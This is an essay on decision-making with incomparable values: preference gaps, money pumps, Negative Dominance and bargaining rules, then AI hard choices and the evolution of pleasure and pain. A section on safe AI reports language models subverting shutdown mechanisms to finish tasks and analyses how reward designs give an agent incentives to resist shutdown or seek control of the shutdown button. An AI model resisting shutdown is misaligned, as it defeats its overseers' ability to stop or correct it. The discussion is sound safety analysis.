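The agent prefers North to East because North is better in case 1 and the agent has no preference in the other two cases. In the same way, it prefers East to South because of case 2, and South to North because of case 3. The three gambles give the same years with the same probabilities, yet the agent would pay to go round the circle, as the academic did. Never Worse is weaker, because it only specifies when a preference isn't compulsory. But Doody argues that any plausible theory that includes it still violates Transitivity.

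Francis and Gustafsson also argue directly for preferring Improved. Neutrality would settle the matter, but their opponents reject it for prizes that an agent can't compare, so they start with prizes that it can. Suppose Ruin is a year with less achievement and more suffering than either Expedition or Quiet. The agent presumably doesn't care whether heads brings Expedition and tails brings Ruin or the other way round, and the same goes for Quiet and Ruin. Now consider four gambles on three equally likely cases:

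| Gamble | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Expedition | Quiet | Ruin |
| B | Ruin | Quiet | Expedition |
| C | Quiet | Ruin | Expedition |
| D | Quiet | Expedition | Ruin |

Each gamble comes from the one above it by swapping Ruin with one other year. If the agent can ignore any case in which two gambles give the same prize, it is indifferent between each gamble and the next, and so, by transitivity, between A and D. A and D differ only in that Expedition and Quiet are swapped between the first two cases. So the agent is indifferent to that swap, and it should prefer Improved to Plain.

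Doody reaches the same verdict about Hare's puzzle from another set of weak principles, and then shows that they have an awkward consequence. Suppose you can't compare a ski holiday with a beach holiday, and a coin toss has put a voucher for one in a large box and a voucher for the other in a small box. You can take the large box and $17.50, or have a die rolled. A roll of 2 to 6 gives you the large box and $20, and a 1 gives you the small box and no money. Five times out of six, the die gives you the same holiday as the first option and more money. On a 1 it gives you only the other holiday, which you don't like less than the first holiday with $17.50. Yet Doody's principles require you to prefer the first option.

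Doody thinks the most promising responses are to accept this verdict or to give up Transitivity. Accepting the verdict seems easier, because each option gives you an even chance of either holiday and the die brings only about $16.67 on average.

### Preferring a gamble without preferring its prizes

In Hare's puzzle, each improved year is better than one of the plain ones. Harvey Lederman found a case without even that much to go on. Suppose the agent can also choose Middle, a year with 6.75 points of achievement and 3.5 of suffering. At the two ends of its range of weights, the scores are:

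| Option | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expedition | 4 | 1 |
| Quiet | 3 | 2.5 |
| Middle | 3.25 | 1.5 |
| Fair coin between Expedition and Quiet | 3.5 | 1.75 |

The agent has no preference between Middle and Expedition, or between Middle and Quiet. But the coin flip averages 7 points of achievement and 3.5 of suffering, so it beats Middle by a quarter of a point at every weight. An agent that prefers whichever option scores higher at all its weights therefore prefers the coin flip to Middle, even though it prefers neither of the flip's possible outcomes to Middle.

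This violates a principle that Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, calls Negative Dominance: an agent that prefers one gamble to another must prefer some prize of the first to some prize of the second. A certain year counts as a gamble with one prize. To see the principle's appeal, suppose we offer the agent all three years and it has no preference among them. We then replace that offer with a choice between Middle and a coin toss between the other two, and now it has a clear preference. We can suppose that the agent neither enjoys gambling nor hates making decisions, either of which would explain the change.

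Lederman thinks the problem is that averages leave out how achievement and suffering go together. This is also why the weighted sum treats a coin toss between (10, 6) and (4, 1) the same as one between (10, 1) and (4, 6). So perhaps the agent should use averages only when a gamble's prizes differ in just achievement or just suffering. Someone who is neutral about risk and values each extra point of achievement equally can hardly object to using averages when only achievement varies.

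However, Lederman shows that even this limited use of averages leads back to the problem, given Independence. One version of the argument concerns changes to a person's achievement and happiness. The person has no preference between their present life and one with 4 more points of achievement and 2 fewer of happiness, or (+4, −2). They also have no preference between their present life and (−2, +4). In terms of weights, this would take a wider range than 1 to 1.5, such as 0.4 to 2.5. The argument has three steps:

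1. Take a gamble with equal chances of (+4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, +4) and (0, −4). The gains and losses in achievement cancel out, and so do those in happiness, so the person is indifferent between this gamble and their present life.
2. Improve two of the prizes, turning (−4, 0) into (−4, +4) and (0, −4) into (+4, −4). The person now prefers the gamble to their present life.
3. Group the prizes in pairs. (+4, 0) and (+4, −4) differ only in happiness, so an even chance of each is as good as (+4, −2). (−4, +4) and (0, +4) differ only in achievement, so an even chance of each is as good as (−2, +4). The whole gamble is therefore as good as a coin toss between (+4, −2) and (−2, +4).

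So the person prefers that coin toss to their present life, though they prefer neither of its prizes to that life. The argument uses Independence, which lets us replace part of a gamble with something equally good without changing how good the whole gamble is. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) shows that the conflict doesn't depend on neutrality about risk, or on each extra unit of a good mattering as much as the last. The paper also develops a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up Independence. Lederman has doubts about both this theory and the alternative of using sets of utility functions, and takes seriously the possibility that rational preferences must be complete.

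Francis and Gustafsson would give up Negative Dominance. They imagine a job offer with a choice of two packages. One pays $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday. The other is a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone for whom every extra dollar matters equally, and so does every extra day, would presumably prefer the first package because it offers more money and more holiday on average, even if they couldn't rank it against either outcome of the toss. Francis and Gustafsson think Negative Dominance is mistaken because it takes into account which prizes are better overall, in addition to the money and holiday that make them better.

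This seems the better view for an agent that will face many such choices. Suppose it chooses between Middle and the coin a hundred times, and the scores add up. Choosing Middle every time brings 675 points of achievement and 350 of suffering. Choosing the coin every time brings about 700 and 350, and there is a more than 99.9% chance that the agent will prefer that total to a hundred Middles. If it kept choosing Middle because neither prize of a single toss was better, it would almost certainly do worse by its own standards. The argument is weaker for an agent that tosses the coin only once, since it will get one of the two years rather than the average.

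All the theories that allow gaps give up Completeness. They differ in what else they give up:

| Theory | Improved or Plain? | Coin or Middle? | What else it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring what every utility function in a set favours | Improved | Coin | Never Worse and Negative Dominance |
| Bader's stochastic dominance | Improved | No verdict | Never Worse |
| Never Worse | Either is permissible | Either is permissible | Neutrality and Independence, and Transitivity if Doody is right |
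| Lederman's theory | Improved | No preference | Never Worse and Independence |

An agent with a single utility function prefers Improved and the coin, and satisfies all these principles. Whatever single weight it uses, it scores at least one of Expedition and Quiet higher than Middle, so its preference for the coin doesn't violate Negative Dominance.

### Which tests an agent with gaps passes

An agent with preference gaps can value both achievement and the avoidance of suffering without contradiction, because its inability to compare Expedition with Quiet doesn't affect whether one year could satisfy both values.

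It fails the requirement to rank every option but meets Jeffrey's weaker condition, because choosing any single weight from 1 to 1.5 would fill all the gaps without breaking another axiom.

How the agent chooses when it has no preference determines whether it avoids outcomes that are worse by its own standards. If it considers each swap separately and picks arbitrarily, it can go from Expedition-plus to Quiet to Expedition, and end with an option it likes less than the one it started with. If it follows Thornley's policy or Petersen's rule, it avoids this loss, but it has to keep track of what it has turned down. Someone who agrees with Gustafsson that lost options should never affect a choice will say that the agent has only hidden a fault in its preferences. But the agent can avoid the loss without choosing something it likes less, so the money pump gives it no strong reason to fill its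 preference gaps.

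## How to decide when the values give no verdict

An agent with preference gaps can avoid losses by keeping track of what it has turned down, but it still has to decide how to spend the year. If it accepts every weight on suffering from 1 to 1.5, it has no preference between Expedition and Quiet, and putting off the decision leaves it with whatever happens by default. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls this "decisional inescapability", meaning that people may have to choose even if they have not finished judging.

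### Choosing any option that nothing beats

On one common view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls optimisation, a justified choice must be at least as good as every alternative. Neither Expedition nor Quiet is at least as good as the other, so an agent that optimises can't justify choosing either. Sen's alternative, maximisation, lets the agent choose any option as long as no available option is better. It may therefore choose either Expedition or Quiet when those are the only options. If it is offered all four years, it may choose Expedition-plus or Quiet-plus, but not the plain versions.

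This rule doesn't need a common scale, and its exclusions aren't arbitrary. Raz adds that there are reasons for each of the remaining options, so someone who takes one of them is acting on reasons. But the agent still has no reason to take Expedition instead of Quiet. Chang thinks this is a serious gap if the two years are incomparable, because in her view only a positive relation between options, such as better, equal or on a par, can make a choice rational. Her requirement seems too strict, since the agent has to do something and neither year is worse than the other.

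Whether picking arbitrarily is good enough may depend on the stakes. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, contrasts choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona with the choice of Jean-Paul Sartre's student between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Tossing a coin is fine for the holiday but seems wrong for the student. A dangerous year-long journey is probably closer to the student's case.

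Sen's rule can also allow too much. A stricter rule allows only options that are best on at least one acceptable weighting. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) defines versions of both. The two rules give different results for Middle, the year with 6.75 points of achievement and 3.5 of suffering. Sen's rule allows Middle because neither Expedition nor Quiet beats it at every weight from 1 to 1.5. The stricter rule excludes it because it beats Expedition only at weights above 1.3 and Quiet only at weights below 1.1, so it is never best. The stricter rule seems better here, because a coin toss between Expedition and Quiet beats Middle at every acceptable weight.

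Neither rule chooses between Expedition and Quiet. Benavoli and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often choose in two stages. They first narrow the options to those that no other option beats, then choose among these by some other criterion, often with an element of chance. Most of the remaining proposals are candidates for that second criterion.

### Committing to an option

Chang thinks an agent can do better than pick arbitrarily. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her view, "given" reasons come from facts about the options, such as the success of the journey and the cold. When the given reasons leave two options on a par, the agent can create a "will-based" reason for one by committing to it. An agent that commits to Expedition gains a new reason to go, which it can cite when someone offers it Quiet a week later.

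This new reason can't simply add points to Expedition's score. For Expedition to beat Quiet at every weight from 1 to 1.5, the commitment would have to add more than 1.5 points. Expedition would then also beat Expedition-plus, and the agent would turn down an extra success with no drawback because it had committed to the journey without it. Chang avoids this result because will-based reasons count only when given reasons run out, and the given reasons favour Expedition-plus. Her proposal therefore doesn't put commitment, achievement and suffering on one scale.

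The commitment is still arbitrary, because the agent had no more reason to commit to Expedition than to Quiet. It also may not last. If an agent can create a reason by an act of will, it can presumably withdraw that reason the same way, perhaps when the expedition becomes painful.

Broome explains how a choice can bind an agent without creating a new reason. On his view, someone who gives up Expedition-plus for Quiet has also decided on Quiet over any worse version of the journey, including Expedition. They can change their mind and may end up worse off, but this isn't irrational if they disown the earlier decision. It would be puzzling only if they endorsed both decisions at once. Thornley's policy is stricter because it rules out Expedition even if the agent disowns the earlier choice.

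Ordinary reasons are often enough to keep someone from switching. An explorer who turns back after three weeks has suffered and achieved very little, so going on may now score better than turning back. Nien-hê Hsieh points out that success in a career may require a person to adopt a favourable attitude to it, and the same could be true of an expedition. But these reasons apply only once the agent has started, so they don't help it decide where to start.

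### Making the ends more precise

Perhaps the agent can't decide because it hasn't worked out what it wants. Richardson (1994) argues that people can determine their final ends rationally, rather than having to take them as fixed and reason only about means. His method is to specify an end by replacing a vague version with a more definite one. He had developed the idea in his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, which also raises the worry of how to avoid specifying ends arbitrarily.

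Suppose the agent asks what sort of achievement it cares about and concludes that it wants to make things other people can use. Reaching a place that others have already reached does little to achieve that. If the agent therefore lowers Expedition's achievement score from 10 points to 8, it prefers Quiet at every weight from 1 to 1.5. Alternatively, it might think about suffering and conclude that it minds fear and humiliation much more than cold it has agreed to put up with. If that reduces Expedition's suffering from 6 points to 4, the agent prefers Expedition at every weight in that range.

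Since the agent could reach either answer, it needs a way to tell a good specification from an excuse for doing what it already wanted to do. Richardson relies on practical coherence, which requires a specification to fit the agent's other ends and considered judgements. Someone who has always admired explorers for repeating famous old routes can't easily claim that only useful achievements matter. This constrains the choice, but two different specifications might fit equally well. Richardson doesn't offer a formula for choosing between them. In a review of *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, Garver quotes Richardson's remark that practical reasoning "cannot be usefully formalized as having a 'logic' of its own".

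Specification doesn't require a common scale, because the agent changes its description of what it wants, not the rate at which it trades one value for another. It works better for achievement than for suffering. People often discover that they wanted some kinds of success and not others, but frostbite hurts just as much however the agent describes its aims. If the agent stops counting that pain, it has given up part of a value rather than clarified it.

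### Fitting both into a plan of life

The agent might also be wrong to consider one year at a time. In the 1960s W. F. R. Hardie asked whether Aristotle's highest good, a flourishing life, is a "dominant" end or an "inclusive" one. A dominant end is a single good that everything else serves, while an inclusive end has other goods as its parts. J. L. Ackrill defended the inclusive reading. He pointed out that a golfer putts for the sake of playing golf, but putting is part of the game and not a means to it. In the same way, a person can value achievement for itself and also as part of a good life. John Rawls thought of a person's good as a plan of life with room for many aims. He found it irrational, or more likely mad, to subordinate everything to one of them.

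On this view, the agent can go on the journey one year and stay at home the next. But adding up the scores doesn't show that it should:

| Two-year plan | Achievement | Suffering | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expedition twice | 20 | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| One of each | 14 | 7 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Quiet twice | 8 | 2 | 6 | 5 |

The agent has no preference between any two of these plans. If it chooses one of each because it wants a life with both adventure and rest, its reason comes from caring about variety as well as achievement and suffering. Rawls accepted that the principles of rational choice would leave a person with several acceptable plans, and that the person would then have to decide by reflecting carefully on what each would be like.

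An inclusive end doesn't have to be a deeper value, just as philosophical talent isn't one in Chang's hiring example. An agent that could rank every possible plan would have a single scale, but seeing its values as parts of one life doesn't give it that ranking.

### Bargaining between values

Another approach is to imagine that two people must agree on how the agent spends its year. One cares only about achievement and the other only about avoiding suffering. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for such bargains. We first specify a fallback, which is what both sides get if they fail to agree. For each option, we then multiply the two sides' gains over the fallback, and we choose the option with the highest product.

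Suppose the agent will spend the year in a tiring temporary job, with 2 points of achievement and 7 of suffering, if it never decides. Compared with that job, Expedition gains 8 points of achievement and avoids 1 point of suffering, so the product of these two improvements is 8. Quiet gains 2 and avoids 6, so its product is 12. This is the larger product, so the agent stays at home.

One clear advantage of the rule over a weighted sum is that the agent never has to say how many points of achievement a point of suffering is worth, because changing the scale doesn't change the order. If we scored suffering out of 100 instead of 10, every product would simply be ten times as large. Nash derived the rule from a few conditions, including that the units make no difference and that the two sides are treated alike if their positions are the same.

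However, a great deal depends on the fallback:

| Option | Product if the fallback has 7 points of suffering | Product if it has 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Expedition-plus | 8.5 | 34 |
| Expedition | 8 | 32 |
| Quiet-plus | 15 | 22.5 |
| Quiet | 12 | 18 |

If the fallback is made more painful, the agent chooses the expedition. This makes some sense when two people are bargaining, because the one with more to lose if talks fail will usually concede more. But it is a strange reason for a single agent to accept a painful year when it can choose Quiet and nobody is threatening it with the temporary job.

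Nash's rule also covers lotteries. With the less painful fallback, the best lottery between Expedition and Quiet gives Expedition about a 43% chance. The lottery's expected gains are 4.6 and about 3.8, and their product is about 17.6, so the agent prefers the lottery to either year. If the agent draws Expedition, it will want to draw again, so it must be able to commit to the result. Preferring the lottery to either year also violates Independence.

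The rule restores a single scale, because once the agent has a fallback, the product gives a number to every year that improves on it. But the exchange rates it implies can be very far from the agent's own. Starting from Quiet, an agent following the rule would accept another point of suffering for half a point of achievement, a trade it would refuse at any weight from 1 to 1.5.

We can fix this by changing the bargainers, so that one uses a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 1.5. With the first fallback, Expedition gets 9 × 9.5 = 85.5 and Quiet gets 8 × 11 = 88. With the more painful fallback, Expedition gets 168 and Quiet gets 170.5, so Quiet wins again. The full order in both cases is Quiet-plus, Expedition-plus, Quiet, Expedition, the same as a single weight between 1.2 and 1.3 would give. An agent that likes this result has a way to choose a weight, which depends on treating the two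 ends of its range as equally important.

### Letting the situation decide

Ajantaival asked how a mind could settle conflicts between final values if it had no common currency for them. Kaj Sotala replied by describing a simple mind in which the situation determines which value it acts on. Normally it wants to play games. When its blood sugar is low it wants food, and when it is in danger it wants to run away. If it is in danger and also has low blood sugar, it wants to freeze. This pattern was useful for survival on average, but the mind isn't trying to maximise survival or anything else.

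Sotala thinks human minds often settle conflicts between goals without reasoning about which goals matter more. One set may come to dominate because of the person's life history and neurobiology. He compares this to governments, where parliamentary procedure and voting systems help determine which side gets its way.

This is a good answer to the claim that a mind needs a common currency to act. As another participant in the discussion observed, people always end up doing something, even if it is only procrastinating. But this answer explains what the agent will do without helping it decide. Suppose the agent is inclined to go on the expedition after reading about explorers and to stay at home after a cold walk. It can then predict its choice, or even control that choice by deciding what to read, but it still has to work out which mood to trust.

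Following moods can also leave an agent worse off. If it gives suffering more weight when it is timid than when it is bold, it can lose achievement without suffering any less.

Sometimes the situation does provide a reason. A hungry person has more reason to eat than someone who has just had lunch. An agent could also look at how its moods alternate, decide that the arrangement serves it well, and keep it. That would be a resolution, because the agent would have endorsed the process and not just undergone it.

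### Whether an optimiser can recognise a hard choice

Chang and Bryce Goodman argue that current AI design leaves no room for hard choices. Wang argues more specifically that AI agents built to optimise several objectives can neither identify hard choices nor resolve them.

Engineers usually handle multiple objectives in one of two ways. The planning software in a self-driving car typically adds up weighted scores for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and picks the path with the best total. An agent that did this with a weight of 1.3 on suffering would choose Quiet over Expedition without noticing any difficulty. The other method is to list the options that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues did this for the distribution of donated livers in the United States. They simulated hundreds of policies, compared them on deaths,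 regional fairness and other outcomes, and left the choice among the best trade-offs to policymakers.

Wang points out that such a list doesn't identify the hard choices. If the only options are Quiet and Washout (the journey with 4.5 points of achievement and 6 of suffering), both belong on the list, though Quiet is clearly better overall. The list is also the same whether the agent is indifferent between two options or has a preference gap.

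Wang thinks this matters for three reasons. Many values people want AI systems to respect have no single correct set of weights, so a system that needs exact weights will misrepresent them. People may also distrust an agent that never finds a choice hard, as they would distrust Sartre's student if he had decided easily. And systems that learn from human choices can be misled, because someone who goes to Lisbon may have preferred it, picked it at random, or come to prefer it only after long thought.

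To remedy this, Wang suggests an ensemble of reward models that weigh the objectives slightly differently. The agent has a preference only when all the models agree. An ensemble with one model at a weight of 1 and another at 1.5 is the same as the earlier agent with a range of weights. Wang hasn't tested the idea, but it suggests that the limitation comes from using a single set of weights rather than from optimisation itself, since each model in the ensemble is an optimiser.

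The argument is weakest for large language models. Wang says they role-play a decision-maker by predicting text and don't weigh objectives of their own, and that no study has shown them identifying incomparable options. But describing a system as predicting text doesn't settle whether it has preferences, any more than describing a brain as firing neurons does. Wang also thinks behaviour alone can't clearly separate a preference gap from indifference or uncertainty. But researchers could test for indifference by offering a model Expedition or Quiet many times and then slightly improving one of them. An indifferent model should then choose the improved option every time. Uncertainty would be harder to rule out.

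To resolve a hard choice, in Wang's sense, an agent must form a preference it lacked by deliberating, without learning anything new about the options. People do this by reconsidering their ends, and Sartre's student would have remade himself in the process. Wang argues that no known AI system can change its objectives in a comparable way. Some algorithms modify their own reward models, but within a framework that people designed for their own purposes. Wang takes this limitation as a fact and doesn't claim to prove that it is permanent.

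It is also unclear whether we should want to remove it. An agent that can revise its objectives may end up with ones its users would reject, and its decisions may be harder to interpret. The alternatives are to pass hard choices to a person, as Chang recommends, or to pick at random. A self-driving car can't hand over every difficult manoeuvre in time, and picking at random may be inappropriate when a lot is at stake. Wang leaves the question open.

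### Whether safe AI needs gaps and priorities

Benavoli and colleagues argue that safe AI systems must be able to represent preference gaps and absolute priorities. They model an AI assistant whose only objective is to satisfy a person's preferences, which it learns from the person's choices. When the assistant has a proposal, it can act on it, do nothing, or defer to the person, who can approve the proposal or switch the assistant off. If the person never makes mistakes, deferring is never worse than acting or doing nothing. If the person does make mistakes and the assistant is certain what they want, deferring is never best, because it only adds the risk that the person will choose wrongly.

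Suppose a person with gaps repeatedly chooses between Expedition and Quiet, each time using a weight drawn at random from 1 to 1.5. They will choose Expedition about 40% of the time. An assistant that assumes they have one fixed weight will treat these reversals as errors, though the person has made no mistake. If the assistant is also certain of that weight, it will have no reason to defer to them. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people must be able to report that two options are incomparable, and that the assistant must learn several utility functions. They prove that deferring to a person who makes no mistakes is then never worse than the alternatives.

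This is a good reason not to force people to choose when collecting data about their preferences. It is a weaker argument that AI systems need incomplete preferences. By the paper's own results, an assistant with a single utility function may still defer if it is uncertain enough about what the person wants. And if the person makes real mistakes, an assistant that is certain of the person's preferences will avoid supervision even if it has learned several utility functions.

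The argument for absolute priority concerns shutdown. The paper cites tests in which language models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Suppose an agent gets 1,000 points for obeying a shutdown order and 1 point for each task it completes. If it expects to complete more than 1,000 further tasks by ignoring the order, it does better to ignore it. A larger finite bonus only raises that threshold. An infinite bonus fails too, because infinity plus one equals infinity plus two, so the agent would value all outcomes in which it gets the bonus equally, however many tasks it completed.

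Benavoli and colleagues therefore give each outcome two numbers, one for compliance with the person's instruction and one for the task. The agent compares outcomes on compliance first, and on the task only if there is a tie. Compliance means shutting down when told to and staying on otherwise, so the agent has no reason to prevent a shutdown or to cause one. Absolute priority for suffering has the same structure. The strict ordering is necessary only if the possible gains from tasks have no limit, since the paper also proves that a large enough finite bonus for compliance works when the number of possible acts is finite.

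Small risks are a problem here too. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They reply that a shutdown order is clearer, and that engineers can prepare for the consequences, for example by having a pilot ready when an autopilot switches off. But an agent that compares probabilities would still put a tiny increase in its chance of receiving a shutdown order ahead of any task, and might spend all its time checking for messages. The model also leaves out time. Thornley has pointed out that a patient agent may accept a worse outcome now to gain influence over the shutdown button later. Benavoli and colleagues leave that problem to future research, along with the question of how to build their two-part objective into a working system.

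## Why evolution produced both pleasure and pain

An engineer can choose a machine's objective, but animals got theirs from natural selection. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) draws this contrast for reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number, and an engineer writes the rule that assigns it. In animals, pleasure and pain seem to serve a similar function, and biologists trace them to evolution.

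It isn't obvious why animals need both pleasure and pain. An animal might get by on pleasure alone, if a burn felt less pleasant than a meal, or on pain alone, if eating only reduced its pain.

An evolutionary account of pleasure and pain would explain why people seek some things and dread others, but it wouldn't show that they are right to. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng makes this distinction in *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), which proposes a science of animal welfare. He cites Hume's law, that no conclusion about what ought to be done follows from facts alone. For example, showing that an action would make dogs happier doesn't by itself show that anyone ought to do it.

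### Moving the zero point

For a simple learner, the difference between reward and punishment can disappear. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, considers a program that runs for a fixed number of steps, T, and tries to maximize its total reward. Adding a constant c to every reward raises every plan's total by T × c, so the best plan stays the same.

One such program balances a pole. Its reward is 0 while the pole is up and −1 when the pole falls. If we add 2 to each reward, the program gets 2 while the pole is up and 1 when it falls. Every reward is now positive, but the program's incentive to keep the pole up is unchanged. Tomasik thinks it would be absurd if this change turned suffering into happiness.

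The sign of the rewards does matter if the program can affect how long it runs. Suppose one plan lasts 5 steps with a reward of −1 per step, and another lasts 10 steps with a reward of −0.6 per step. The totals are −5 and −6, so the shorter plan is better. Adding 1 to every reward changes the totals to 0 and 4, so the longer plan is better. This suggests that an experience is positive if it is better than having no experience. Tomasik doubts that this is the whole explanation, because pain and pleasure would still feel different to him if he knew exactly when he was going to die.

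A shift can also affect a program while it is still learning, even though the best plan stays the same. According to *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022), adding a constant to every reward has the same effect as changing the program's initial estimates of how good its options are. If those estimates start at zero and every reward is negative, whatever the program tries will look worse than what it hasn't tried, so it explores. If every reward is positive, it tends to stick with what it knows.

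In his lecture notes on Marvin Minsky's *The Emotion Machine*, the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert tries to design a robot that learns to look after itself from positive feelings alone. The first version gets considerable pleasure from nursing an injured leg, so it would treat its injuries carefully but also try to get injured. A second gets pleasure from noticing that it has narrowly escaped injury, so it looks for danger. A third is happier the safer it feels, but Schubert asks what would stop it from neglecting an accidental injury.

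The first two robots fail because they get more pleasure after a mishap or a near miss than they would have had by staying safe. We can fix this without pain. Suppose the robot gets 10 for each hour it is healthy, 5 for each hour it spends nursing an injury, and 0 for each hour it neglects one. It would avoid getting hurt, and would look after itself if it were injured. Schubert considered shifting the scale in this way, and suspected it might not get rid of pain. If the injured robot still yelled for help and struggled to get repaired, it would be behaving just as if it were suffering.

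So positive numbers alone can guide a robot safely. However, the repaired robot gets a strong signal during every healthy hour, which could be wasteful if strong signals take a lot of resources to produce.

### What signals cost

Ng thinks that enjoyment and suffering both use energy and tissue, and that this is why we feel neutral most of the time.

Suppose an animal spends 5 out of 100 hours injured, 5 eating and 90 doing nothing much. For its feelings to guide its behaviour, an hour of eating must feel 10 units better than an ordinary hour, and an hour of injury 10 units worse. Suppose also that a feeling uses one unit of energy per hour for each unit of strength.

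| Signals used | Injury | Ordinary hour | Eating | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −10 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Pleasure only | 0 | 10 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Pain only | −20 | −10 | 0 | 1,000 |

All three arrangements give the animal the same reasons to eat and to avoid injury, but using both signals takes a tenth of the resources. This is because the two signals mark only the few things worth seeking and the few worth avoiding, rather than everything else.

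Ng also assumes that each additional unit of feeling uses more resources than the last, which favours using both pleasure and pain even when there are no ordinary hours. Suppose the resources a feeling uses equal the square of its strength. Rewarding success with 10 units of pleasure and leaving failure neutral then uses 100 units of resources per success. Rewarding success with 5 units of pleasure and punishing failure with 5 units of pain creates the same difference between success and failure, but uses only 25 units per success and 25 per failure.

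In *The Role of Emotional Suffering in the Animal Kingdom* (2025), Walter Veit, a philosopher who studies animal consciousness, gives a reason that doesn't depend on energy. Veit suggests that negative feelings matter more in evolution because they keep animals away from harm, but that animals also need positive feelings to weigh risks against rewards, such as when food lies near a predator. This is plausible, though it doesn't rule out weighing them on a scale that is positive throughout.

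Neither explanation shows that pain is worth having for the person who feels it. Ng's argument implies only that pain may have been a way to keep that person's ancestors alive that used few resources.

### Ng's model

Ng turned the cost argument into a mathematical model of how much animals enjoy and suffer. He simplifies their lives to two outcomes. An animal either succeeds, by surviving and mating, and gets enjoyment E, or it fails and gets suffering S. There are n failures for every success. The model makes three assumptions about costs:

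- Enjoyment and suffering both use up resources.
- Each extra unit of either costs more than the one before.
- Suffering costs about as much to produce as the same amount of enjoyment.

Selection favours animals that try hard to succeed. An animal's incentive to try is the difference between how success and failure feel, which is E + S. If C<sub>E</sub> is what a success's enjoyment costs and C<sub>S</sub> is what a failure's suffering costs, Ng's model says that selection makes E + S as large as possible while keeping

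C<sub>E</sub> + n × C<sub>S</sub>

constant. The second cost is multiplied by n because n animals suffer for each one that succeeds.

For each animal that succeeds, n fail, so a unit of resources that could all go to one success has to be shared among n failures. At the best split, moving resources between enjoyment and suffering gains nothing, so an extra unit spent on a single animal must add n times as much to suffering as it would to enjoyment. Since returns diminish, each success gets more resources for enjoyment than each failure gets for suffering. Ng calls this a "God-made" fairness between species, because where failure is more common, each failure hurts less compared with how good success feels.

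Ng nevertheless concluded that total suffering exceeds total enjoyment whenever failures outnumber successes, a claim he called the Buddhist Premise. In many species, failures vastly outnumber successes. A bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs in a brood, and if the population is stable, nearly all the offspring die before they can breed.

### The error in the proof

Ng inferred this last step from a diagram, but it doesn't follow from his assumptions. Groff and Ng (2019) corrected the error in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*. When failures become more common, more animals suffer but each suffers less, and either effect can be larger.

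Which one wins depends on how quickly the cost of a feeling rises with its strength. With nine failures for each success, three possible cost rules give these results:

| Cost of a feeling of strength x | Enjoyment per success ÷ suffering per failure | Total suffering ÷ total enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| x³ | 3 | 3 |
| x² | 9 | 1 |
| x<sup>4/3</sup> | 729 | 1/81 |

All three rules satisfy Ng's original assumptions. Suffering predominates under the first, and the totals are equal under the second. The third, which is Groff and Ng's counterexample, gives 81 times as much enjoyment as suffering.

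To guarantee that suffering predominates, we must assume that the square of a feeling's strength, not just the strength itself, rises more and more slowly as resources are added. Groff and Ng know of no clear evidence on whether this is true, so they conclude that the model can't settle whether nature contains more suffering or more enjoyment.

They also try a curve in which the strength of a feeling rises with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. Perception works roughly this way. For example, people find a 100-centimetre line as easy to tell from a 110-centimetre one as a 10-centimetre line from an 11-centimetre one. The balance of enjoyment and suffering still depends on how many resources each animal can spend on feelings. On one version of the curve, with 1.5 units per animal, enjoyment predominates at two failures per success and suffering at nine. With 1 unit, going from two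 failures per success to five makes the average animal better off. In a talk about the paper, Groff said that applying findings about perception to how many resources feelings require is a huge leap.

It is also unclear what the costs are. Groff and Ng suggest that they might be the chemicals that carry signals between brain cells, the energy to make them, or side effects such as distraction. If feelings mainly serve to focus attention rather than to reward and punish, the model would have to change. Tomasik commented that he gave such arguments little weight because they are so theoretical, and Groff agreed.

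### Objections to balancing the costs

After the correction, some people drew the more comforting conclusion that if a kind of suffering is common and hard to avoid, selection will have made it mild. Gloor (2026), in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, calls this the "Evening Out Argument". He finds it plausible for adult mayflies, which live for a day or two and gain little from learning to protect their limbs. But it fails for sea turtles. Most die early, but a survivor may need its limbs for 50 to 80 years. Selection shapes turtles through those survivors, and it can't switch pain on only after the dangerous period is over.

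Gloor's main objection concerns feelings that motivate behavior without teaching a lesson. Pain from a burn can teach an animal to avoid fire, but hunger has to make it look for food today, even if it was hungry yesterday. If hunger faded with repetition, the animal would stop foraging. Fear also has to persist in prey animals, because they need to stay alert even when no predator is nearby. Gloor expects these feelings to be unpleasant more often than pleasant, because a body has many more ways to go wrong than to work well.

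This is a good reason to think that hunger can't fade, but a weaker reason to think that it must be unpleasant. The difference between how it feels to be hungry and to be fed makes an animal forage, so an animal that felt neutral when hungry and delighted when fed would have the same incentive. If it were hungry most of the time, Ng's cost argument would even favour that arrangement. Gloor can reply that evolution makes small changes to what already exists and can't redesign an animal's feelings whenever its circumstances change. He cites the wild-animal researcher Mal Graham, who gives the example of the human spine, which we inherited from ancestors that walked on four legs and which causes a lot of back pain.

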